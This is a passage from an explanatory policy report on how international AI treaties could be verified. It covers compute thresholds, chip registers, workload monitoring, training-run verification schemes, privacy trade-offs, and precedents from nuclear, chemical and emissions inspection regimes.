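10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

So a single chip would need most of a year to reach the size at which reporting begins. The table gives the times for one chip, for the 16 chips that MIRI would allow outside declared facilities, and for the 2,800 at which Plan A would start to account for a company's holdings.

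| Size of run | 1 chip | 16 chips | 2,800 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (MIRI: reporting begins) | 290 days | 18 days | 2½ hours |
| 10²³ FLOP (MIRI: post-training limit) | 8 years | 6 months | 1 day |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI: general limit) | 80 years | 5 years | 10 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (frontier in the US export rule) | 8,000 years | 500 years | nearly 3 years |

The sixteen-chip rule works well against large new models but less well against post-training. A cluster just within the limit would have to run for five years to break the general ban, and the resulting model would be long out of date unless algorithms had improved a great deal. The same cluster could pass the post-training limit in six months without being in a declared facility, and it could do a reportable run in less than three weeks. MIRI's draft therefore relies partly on small owners being honest or on someone noticing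 what they do.

Plan A's threshold of 2,800 chips makes more sense for a plan concerned with frontier training than for one meant to stop runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. A company just under the threshold could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in ten days, but it would need almost three years for a single frontier run.

### Who would be covered

MIRI's draft would require every large cloud provider and AI developer to declare its clusters, along with national laboratories and probably many drug companies, banks and trading firms. Nobody seems to have counted the clusters above the draft's threshold, but three servers in a building are enough to reach it, so the owners probably number in the thousands worldwide. That is a small fraction of all organisations, though many more than the handful of companies that train frontier models.

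Some university laboratories would be subject to inspections and others would not. MIRI says 16 H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. A laboratory with 24 would have to move them to a declared facility or have its own building declared, and accept continuous checks on their use. Its cluster could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about 12 days, but the agency would first have 30 days to review the application and could extend that period. A laboratory with 16 chips would avoid the inspections but would still have to report a run of that size.

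The training rules would cover small firms that rent chips rather than own them. A training run of 10²² FLOP, the threshold for reporting, takes about 7,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $14,000 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. At the same price, the ban would begin at runs that cost about $1.4 million. A start-up or a large research grant could pay for the smaller run, and a moderately successful company could afford the larger one.

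Plan A would reach fewer organisations, at least at first. At most 100,000 companies could each hold over 0.001% of the world's computing power, and a few large companies own most AI chips. If those few held 90% of the computing power, at most 10,000 others could exceed the threshold, and the true figure would surely be far lower. Most universities would be exempt from this first accounting. But Alexander's list of duties sets no minimum size for buyers, so smaller buyers might still have to register later.

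People disagree about how the treaties would affect hobbyists with powerful home computers. Neither plan would register an ordinary phone or laptop, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. In online discussion of MIRI's draft, a critic complained that its supporting material compared the H100 with ordinary processors, which made the H100 look tens to thousands of times faster than a home computer. A gaming graphics card is a fairer comparison. One of the drafters accepted that the best consumer cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100, and expected some desktop cards sold for AI work to count as controlled chips. The definition of an AI chip allows this because it can include hardware that people have repurposed for AI.

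The limit would make little difference to most enthusiasts, though the critic is right about the comparison. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so it would take roughly 50 to 160 home machines to reach the limit. Someone with four gaming cards in a spare room would be well below it. A gaming café with a hundred PCs could exceed it if the treaty's annexes counted its graphics cards as AI chips, because machines in the same place form a cluster even if nobody uses them for AI. A few hundred volunteers who pooled their home computers over the internet to train a model could also exceed it. The draft would treat their machines as one cluster and, because they couldn't realistically move them all into a declared facility, would in effect forbid the project.

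The draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips so that they notice when anyone assembles a larger cluster. If the annexes include high-end graphics cards, shops may have to record who buys them, including people who buy only one.

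## How monitoring works and what each method reveals

How closely inspectors have to look depends on the rule they are enforcing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job into four questions:

- Does anyone have a large stock of AI chips that they haven't declared?
- Are the declared data centres doing work that nobody has declared?
- Is the declared work what the company claims it is?
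- Does that work comply with the rules?

A treaty that only capped the number of chips each side could own would raise just the first question, and inspectors could ignore what the chips were doing. A limit on training runs also raises the other questions, and answering those can involve giving inspectors access to a company's code, data and staff.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. They warn that to check how someone uses a few dozen chips, inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards instead. MIRI's sixteen-chip limit is well below the scale Baker's team studied, so their findings don't show that anyone could enforce it.

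### Looking from outside

Governments can learn a fair amount about data centres without anyone's permission. Commercial satellites can photograph objects less than a metre across, such as cooling units, and infrared cameras pick up the heat that chips give off. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. Such images show where a data centre is, roughly how big it is and perhaps whether it is running, but nothing about the company's models or the people who use them.

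A site's electricity use gives a better idea of scale. A monitor can only roughly convert energy into FLOP, because AI chips may use from less than 1% to about 90% of their capacity, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up. The site's total electricity use might reveal a large undeclared data centre, but it would be a poor guide to the size of a particular training run.

The monitor would learn more about companies from customs and bank records. Officials could check whether a region imports more AI chips than its declared data centres need. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. These reports name the buyer, and American banks are not allowed to tell customers about them. If banks reported only purchases worth millions of dollars, nearly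 all the reports would concern businesses.

Baker and colleagues classify satellite images and financial audits as supplements because neither can answer any of the four questions alone. Both methods are more useful for choosing where to send an inspector.

### Counting chips and checking where they are

Most proposals start with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) recommends following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Developers can increasingly train a single model across several sites, so the size of any one building matters less.

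A competitor could use a chip register to estimate a company's plans, and an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues think governments could accept the risk of being targeted, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register need not include private individuals, as long as small purchases are exempt.

To check the register, inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start doing this immediately. Inspectors would need physical access, and they would see the building's layout and equipment. The cameras would also film technicians at work, though data centres generally have security cameras already.

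Chips might also report their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow this down to a region. This needn't reveal an exact address or require anyone to enter the building. But it works only if nobody extracts the key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security before rival states could rely on it.

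### Telling training from other work

An accurate count of chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Training and inference use the hardware differently, so a monitor can try to distinguish them by measuring power use, network traffic and how busy each processor is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results come from operators who had no reason to disguise their work, and as of April 2026 researchers had not systematically tested how accurate the classifiers are when operators try to mislead them.

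Even if operators were honest, a classifier with 95% accuracy would leave inspectors a lot of follow-up work. If a data centre ran 1,000 jobs a week, the classifier would misjudge about 50 of them, and inspectors couldn't tell which without looking more closely at the company's work.

Several projects from 2026 try to improve on this. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that uses readings the chips already produce against operators who try to deceive it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns the electric current a chip draws, which a monitor can compare with the work the chip's owner has declared. Researchers now have recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips during training, inference and non-AI work, including some with training concealed in declared inference. *Workload Identification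 with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) applies the same general idea to side channels, which are physical by-products of computing such as power use.

One set of H200 recordings has ten million readings a second, far more detail than an electricity bill. Finer readings can reveal more about a company's methods, just as finer smart meter readings can reveal more about a household. Baker and colleagues would keep the sensors off the internet, let the company check them for hidden functions and have inspectors read the logs on site.

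Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler method that doesn't require inspectors to read code. During training, chips have to constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of updates is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, whereas a thousand-token answer to a user is a few kilobytes of text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the cabling, but they would learn almost nothing about the company's models or users. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment. However, the method only works for chips that the owner is willing to reserve for inference,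 and it wouldn't help inspectors check a training run that the treaty allows.

### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

The idea that inspectors could check training without seeing its content comes largely from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. His scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. A company can therefore hand over a hash today, keep the file secret, and prove later that it hasn't altered the file.

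The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights that it holds. The owner stores this copy, called a snapshot, and the inspectors get only its hash.
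3. The owner also keeps a "training transcript" of each run. It contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. Again, the inspectors get only hashes at first.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner must then produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot.
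5. The owner loads the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training. If it starts from one saved version of the model and uses the same data, it should arrive very close to the next saved version.

The match in the last step is only approximate because small hardware errors accumulate. Once the transcript passes, programs inside the cluster can check whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance by adding up the FLOP or testing what the model can do. The inspectors learn the results without seeing the weights or the data.

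Shavit also worked out how many chips they would have to examine. If a fraction q of an owner's chips hold evidence of a violation, the chance of choosing s chips at random and finding nothing is about (1 − q)ˢ. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and the limit is about 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size spread over a year would occupy about 315 chips, and nearly all of them would hold a useful snapshot, so q is about 0.003. If inspectors examined 770 chips over the year, they would have only a 10% chance of missing the run:

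(1 − 0.003)⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.1

Strictly, this applies to a run that reaches twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first, legal half proves nothing.

Lower limits require many more inspections. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to examine about 7,600 of the same company's chips each year. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could cover the whole world at a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly fewer than the nuclear agency had in 2021. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Plan A's figures imply about nine times as much computing power, which would require roughly 2,000 inspectors at the same limit, or 200 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

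Shavit describes this as a high-level design whose contribution is "isolating a set of open problems". The hardest is the transcript check, since nobody had a provably secure way to detect a false transcript. Inspectors also had no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he would have exempted some chips until someone found a way to do so. Hundreds of thousands of older chips lacked the necessary security features. Finally, the two sides would have to agree on a cluster they both trusted.

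The scheme would also affect more than frontier training runs. A snapshot contains only a fragment of a model, and inspectors can't tell from it whether the run was huge or a small experiment. Owners would therefore have to keep transcripts of every run, however small, on any chip that inspectors might choose. But Shavit leaves out personal computers. He writes that enforcing rules on them would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens", which he considers ethically unacceptable.

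### What researchers have built since

Shavit worked on the transcript problem in a later 2023 paper with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud. According to Baker and colleagues, one of the paper's tests relies on a model remembering its most recent training data unusually well. Inspectors can check whether each saved version of the model shows signs of the data it had supposedly just seen. They can also require the owner to process the data in a verifiably random order. Limited experiments supported both checks, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting false transcripts as an unsolved problem.

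Other researchers want to record a data centre's communications. Network taps between the chips would give the most complete record, but each tap would collect a terabyte of data every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only samples. The most thorough version would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes tapping the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device calculates a hash of everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. Optical splitters let the company see exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The inspectors can later pick a hash and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility. If the company had misreported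 one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of revealing this.

The data includes users' requests and the answers. The inspectors wouldn't read these directly, but the company would have to store them for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification for the device but have not yet built it. They think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

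### Checks that return only a yes or no

A trusted cluster can be set to release only one result, "compliant" or "not compliant". Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and run the computers while the company guards the room and controls everything that leaves it. The result is far too small to contain a 200-gigabyte model, even if the program has access to all of it. Companies would still want some say over the program, to make sure that it runs only the checks the treaty allows. But inspectors might want to keep parts of their tests secret so that companies can't prepare for them, and the two sides would have to negotiate how much to disclose.

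Some AI chips can already do something similar on their own, using a feature called Confidential Computing. The company and the inspectors each supply encrypted data, and the chip decrypts it only for a program that both have approved. The chip then signs the result to prove that it ran that program. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

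That pilot shows that two cooperating parties can test a model without exposing it. Two hostile governments would need much more secure hardware. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology in 2024, and China would have particular reason to distrust a chip designed in America. If the flaws were in the hardware, owners might have to replace their chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore see more promise, at least at first, in separate monitoring devices that can be designed for security and attached to existing chips.

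A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company could prove that a model had produced a certain answer without revealing any of the model's weights. But Baker and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof took about 500,000 times as much computing as the work itself.

Their figure is a rough calculation from early 2025 for inference, not training. One system took 803 seconds to prove a single inference by Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. In ordinary use, the same type of chip produced 668 tokens a second with that model. Proving one second's output would therefore take 803 × 668, or about 536,000, seconds, which is about six days. The calculation assumes that each proof covers only one token, so the overhead would be much smaller if one proof could cover a long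 text.

Proofs have since become faster to generate for some tasks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a model of the same size and a text of 512 tokens, or about a quarter of a second per token. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one covers only the model's main operations. The company first commits to its weights by giving the auditor something like a hash. The auditor then chooses a text, and the company proves how well the model predicts it. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second.

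This method could show whether a finished model has a particular ability. It couldn't enforce a compute threshold, because the proof doesn't cover how the company trained the model. Proving the training itself is still "prohibitively expensive", according to Liang and colleagues. They cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition model. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and frontier models are vastly larger. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, the overall design of its calculations, which many developers keep secret.

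### Asking the people who work there

Inspectors can also question employees. Many people work on a large model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building controlled by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. An employee could use a supervised computer there to read what the company had declared about her work, and tell the inspectors whether it was true.

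Treaty members could also offer whistleblowers money or asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch and received $83 million between them.

These methods need little new technology, but they come closer than any other cooperative method to surveillance in Lyon's narrow sense. Inspectors would learn employees' names, what they work on and what they know. Baker and colleagues suggest checking employees' publications and social media to confirm that a company has sent the right people. They would limit interviews to agreed questions, and they advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could easily abuse them. Whistleblowing might become less reliable as AI takes over more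 of the work, because fewer people would know about any violation.

National intelligence agencies already collect information about other countries' AI programmes without those countries' consent. They may recruit informants, intercept communications or break into computers. This is potentially the most intrusive method, and an engineer whose messages a foreign agency reads will probably never find out. But agencies would do some of this without a treaty, so a treaty would be responsible only for any increase. Good inspections might even reduce the need for spying.

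### What is ready, and what it exposes

| Method | Facility | Company | Individuals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and site power | Location, size, activity | Very little | Nothing | In use elsewhere |
| Registers and inspections | Chip numbers, layout | Purchases and capacity | Staff on site | Possible now |
| Location checks by chips | Approximate location | Very little | Nothing, if the chip is in a data centre | Needs more secure chips |
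| Power sensors and chip readings | Pattern of activity | When it trains, perhaps some methods | Probably nothing | In testing |
| Slow outside connections | Cabling | Which chips it reserves for inference | Nothing | Minor changes to equipment |
| Hashes of all traffic | Volume and timing | Sampled records, checked in a secure facility | Company must store users' requests | Design only |
| Re-running samples in a trusted cluster | Which chips were sampled | Whether its declaration is true | Nothing, if the cluster is secure | Needs research |
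| Confidential Computing | Nothing | A test result | Nothing, if the chip is secure | Pilots, but too weak against states |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nothing | A test result and the model's architecture | Nothing | Impractical for training |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Whatever staff know | Names, jobs and knowledge | Possible now, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything | Potentially anything | Potentially private messages | In use |

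Governments could start monitoring a cap on the number of chips with methods that are available now and reveal little about individuals. Rules about how companies use their chips involve a harder trade-off. Trusted clusters, secure chips and zero-knowledge proofs would reveal the least about a permitted training run, but none of them is ready for use between rival states. Inspectors and interviews are available now, but they expose more or depend on people telling the truth.

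Scher and Thiergart make the same point more hopefully, saying that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. They think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. One exception might be a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and checks what the chip is doing. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Funding for this research was modest that year, with grants of $4.1 million.

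A treaty on training that took effect soon would probably be most intrusive in its early years, because inspectors would need to spend a lot of time inside data centres and question staff until equipment could replace some of this work. Users would be affected mainly if inspectors also checked inference and companies had to keep records of it.

Even the least intrusive equipment would sometimes give unclear results. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors then ask for an explanation, examine more samples and, if necessary, demand more access than the treaty normally allows. Eventually, inspectors might read the code themselves or ask the company to switch off its chips during the investigation. A company's privacy in practice would depend on how often its results were unclear, and no figures for that exist yet.

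## What nuclear, chemical and emissions inspections show

In 2014, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2015), its staff made more than 2,700 ordinary inspections and design checks but used their wider right of access only 78 times, which gives a rough idea of how often they need more than routine access. Defenders of an AI treaty like this precedent because the agency works in almost every country and few people outside the nuclear industry ever meet an inspector. Other precedents from older treaties are less comforting, since some inspectors spied and some powerful states admit hardly any inspectors.

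### How nuclear safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency collects information about a country, decides what to check there, carries out the checks and draws a conclusion.

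Nuclear inspections start with the country's own declarations. Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the government reports them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the next step to a bank audit. Inspectors check the plant's books against the government's reports, then verify that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. They also compare the building with its declared design. Environmental samples can reveal traces of undeclared material.

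The accounts depend on a simple sum:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is almost never exactly zero in plants that handle powders and liquids, because no measurement is perfect. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, inspectors can't tell from its accounts alone whether a missing 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, was stolen or is an ordinary measurement error.

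Seals and cameras help to fill that gap. A broken seal shows an inspector that someone may have opened a container, and a camera records whether anyone moved it. If both are in order, she doesn't have to measure everything again. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and almost 300 unattended systems help to maintain it, some of which send data straight to Vienna. Continuity is hard to restore once lost. Since North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic readings, according to Georgia Tech.

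Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object with a serial number, but accounting for their computing time is harder. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s could account for 99% of their computing time in a year. The missing 1% would equal 1,000 chips running all year, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a training run above the European Union's threshold and more than twelve times MIRI's general limit. An AI inspectorate would therefore need either very complete records or some equivalent of the seal, such as slow outside connections that stop a group of chips from joining a large run.

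### The size of the nuclear inspectorate

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, covering 191 states, according to *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The IAEA also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. For 2024 it counted more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations where it made such field visits, so the average site receives a little over two a year.

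These inspections are fairly cheap. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives nuclear verification €171.4 million for 2026, or 39% of the IAEA's operational budget. That is about €130,000 per site, and the total is well below the $400 million that ten thousand H100 chips would cost. Even so, governments don't always pay their share. In May 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025.

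The IAEA also has experience with thresholds. A state with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", whose original version suspended initial reports and routine inspections. In 2005 the agency's board asked these states to accept a stricter version. Some never did, and the IAEA now says it can't draw any safeguards conclusion about them. A compute threshold would likewise spare small laboratories from inspection, but inspectors couldn't vouch for what happens below it.

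### How a failure widened the inspections

Until the 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), researchers for the US Congress, describe an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq that the yearly inspections of declared sites had almost completely missed. It came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1992 the agency found that North Korea had secretly diverted plutonium from a declared reactor.

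Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state can choose to sign. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that participating states must report on everything from their uranium mines to their nuclear waste, and on related research, manufacturing and exports. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that, with a day's notice, the agency may also ask to visit "any location" it specifies outside the declared sites. The model text limits these visits to environmental sampling, and a government that can't provide access must try to satisfy the agency by other means.

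The wider access has produced results. In his June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said that samples taken in 2019 and 2020 had revealed uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran. But reaching a firm conclusion is slow even with the protocol in force. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* says that the agency, in its report for 2025, concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, and that it was still working towards that conclusion for another 63.

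Inspected states also have rights. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a leaflet from the US government's NNSA, lists the duties of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which include protecting confidential information and letting the state answer questions about its declaration. The agency must also arrange "managed access" if the state requests it, which lets the state hide sensitive things as long as inspectors can still check what they came for. US law adds a procedure for warrants.

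The biggest weakness of this precedent for an AI treaty is that inspections fall mostly on countries other than the great powers. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency reports that in 2024 safeguards applied at only ten selected facilities across the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The American version of the Additional Protocol excludes activities with direct national security significance, and the Russian and Chinese versions give inspectors no physical access at all. An AI inspectorate would most need access to the United States and China, and neither has accepted anything close to the nuclear inspections that Japan and Germany accept.

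Japan and Germany were also reluctant to accept safeguards. According to a US State Department analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, countries worried in the 1960s that safeguards would raise their costs and expose their companies' secrets. The United States offered to open its own civilian plants to the IAEA so that American firms would have no advantage, and the offer was critical in winning the two countries over. AI companies would have much the same worry about competitors, and an American offer to accept inspections first might reassure them too.

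Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a better guide to inspecting a superpower. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate, to make sure none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement was highly intrusive for the two factories but didn't affect the rest of either country. It also depended on missiles being too large to leave by any other route.

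### Sensors for explosions and visits to chemical plants

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies mainly on sensors. Its network of 337 facilities consists of monitoring stations and supporting laboratories. Some stations record vibrations in the ground or sound waves in the oceans and the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. The treaty still isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't. The network runs anyway and has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.

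The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may be the least intrusive verification system in existence. An explosion sends waves through the whole planet, so the instruments don't have to be near the suspected test, and they collect nothing about individuals. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the organisation that runs the network began sharing its readings with tsunami warning centres. This is function creep, but hardly anyone would object to it, because the readings still reveal nothing about individuals. A training run sends out no comparable signal. The data centre running it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does any other busy data centre.

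The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match because it has to deal with an ordinary industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that dual use is harder with AI, because sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But the convention also covers phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use to make plastics. A plant has to declare phosgene production above 30 tonnes a year and becomes liable to inspection above 200 tonnes. A compute threshold also regulates by quantity, but FLOP are a weaker sign of danger than tonnes of phosgene, because two training runs of the same size can produce a weather model and a model that writes attack software.

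The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate in The Hague has about 100 inspectors. In a normal year they visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial plants that qualify for inspection, so many plants can go years without a visit. Plants that make phosgene and similar chemicals get five days' notice, and the visit lasts a day at most. Inspectors tour the equipment, look at records and may take samples to confirm that the plant makes what it declared and none of the most dangerous chemicals.

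The convention also describes managed access in detail. During a challenge inspection, the host country may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover equipment and displays;
- log off computer systems;
- restrict sample analysis to whether particular banned or controlled chemicals are present;
- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all.

The first two would be easy to copy in a data centre, and the fourth resembles the yes-or-no answers from a trusted cluster. Logging off the computers would work less well there, because inspectors can do without the computers in a chemical plant but would come to a data centre to check them.

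No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, the strongest power in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member may demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the convention doesn't let the accused refuse. One reason nobody has done so, the Uppsala team argues, is that a suspect may have a powerful ally. An accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the suspected violation, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The United States has weakened the right further by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Because the power has never been used, it has invaded nobody's privacy, but it may not have deterred much cheating either.

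Inspectors under an AI treaty might use such a power more often and would certainly need to use it faster. The chemical convention gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Nerve agents and their by-products can linger much longer than that, but a company can stop a training run in seconds and copy the model elsewhere in minutes, so MIRI's draft allows only 24 hours. This gives lawyers and others who want to protect people's data much less time to decide what inspectors may see.

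### Emissions reporting

Environmental treaties rely even more on countries' own figures. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments report how much of each controlled chemical they produce, import and export every year. Consumption is then a matter of arithmetic:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol relies on countries to report their own production of banned chemicals and sends no inspectors to check. In 2018, American government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and emissions soon fell again. The official reports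 had been badly incomplete, and scientists could detect the cheating only because CFC-11 escapes into the atmosphere, where other countries can measure it.

The Paris Agreement on climate change is even gentler. Governments mostly calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. If a country burns a million tonnes of coal, and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it reports 2.4 million tonnes. Experts review the reports, but the agreement requires the process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Each country sets its own target, so others gain relatively little from catching it cheating. An AI treaty between rivals could use similar reporting forms, but it could not rely on the same level of trust.

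Emissions trading is stricter because money depends on the figures. In the European Union's scheme, roughly 9,000 power stations, factories and other installations must monitor their own emissions. An accredited independent auditor checks each yearly report, and the operator must hand over a permit for every tonne or pay a fine of more than €100 per tonne. Some large data centres are already in the scheme because of their backup generators. Under an AI equivalent, each data centre would report the computation it used for training and pay an auditor to check the figure. This would be routine paperwork for a large company, but a rival government would want to know who had chosen the auditor.

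Satellites make it possible to check some of this from outside. Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths, so instruments in orbit can detect a large leak from a gas field or a rubbish tip, and those with the highest resolution can trace it to a single site. But detecting a leak doesn't ensure that anyone will stop it. In 2024 the UN Environment Programme reported that it had sent governments and companies about 1,200 warnings of major leaks over two years and received a substantive reply to only about 1% of them.

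Emissions monitoring reveals very little about private individuals. Statisticians can use national fuel sales to work out how much fuel households burn without knowing anything about a particular household. The nuclear, chemical and climate systems all share this advantage to some degree, because they measure quantities of substances such as uranium and methane, which contain no personal information.

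### How far chips resemble uranium

The analogy with nuclear material is strongest in the supply chain. Enriched uranium comes from a few specialised plants and advanced AI chips from a few specialised factories, so inspectors in either case can start from a small number of known places. A register of several million chips that seldom move would be large but not absurd, given that the nuclear agency received nearly a million accounting entries in 2014. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the Blue Lantern programme, in which American officials check foreign buyers of US defence equipment before and after delivery. Officials could check buyers of AI chips in much the same way.

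The analogy is weaker once the chips are in use. Uranium leaves particles on surfaces that inspectors can find years later, whereas an erased chip needn't retain any trace of the model it trained. An inventory can reveal stolen plutonium because the stock shrinks, but it wouldn't reveal a copied model because the original is still there. Inspectors would therefore have to check the computation while it was happening, or rely on records and snapshots that the owner kept. Continuous monitoring matters more for AI than for most nuclear material, and it is the part of nuclear inspection that looks most like surveillance.

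Data centres also handle data that has nothing to do with AI training. A reactor that powers a hospital holds no patient records, but a cloud data centre may process those records on the same type of chip that trains AI models, and perhaps on the same chip an hour later. An inspector's camera at a fuel pond can be set up to film only the fuel, whereas a device that records everything passing through a cluster of chips will also capture patients' records unless its designers take care to prevent this.

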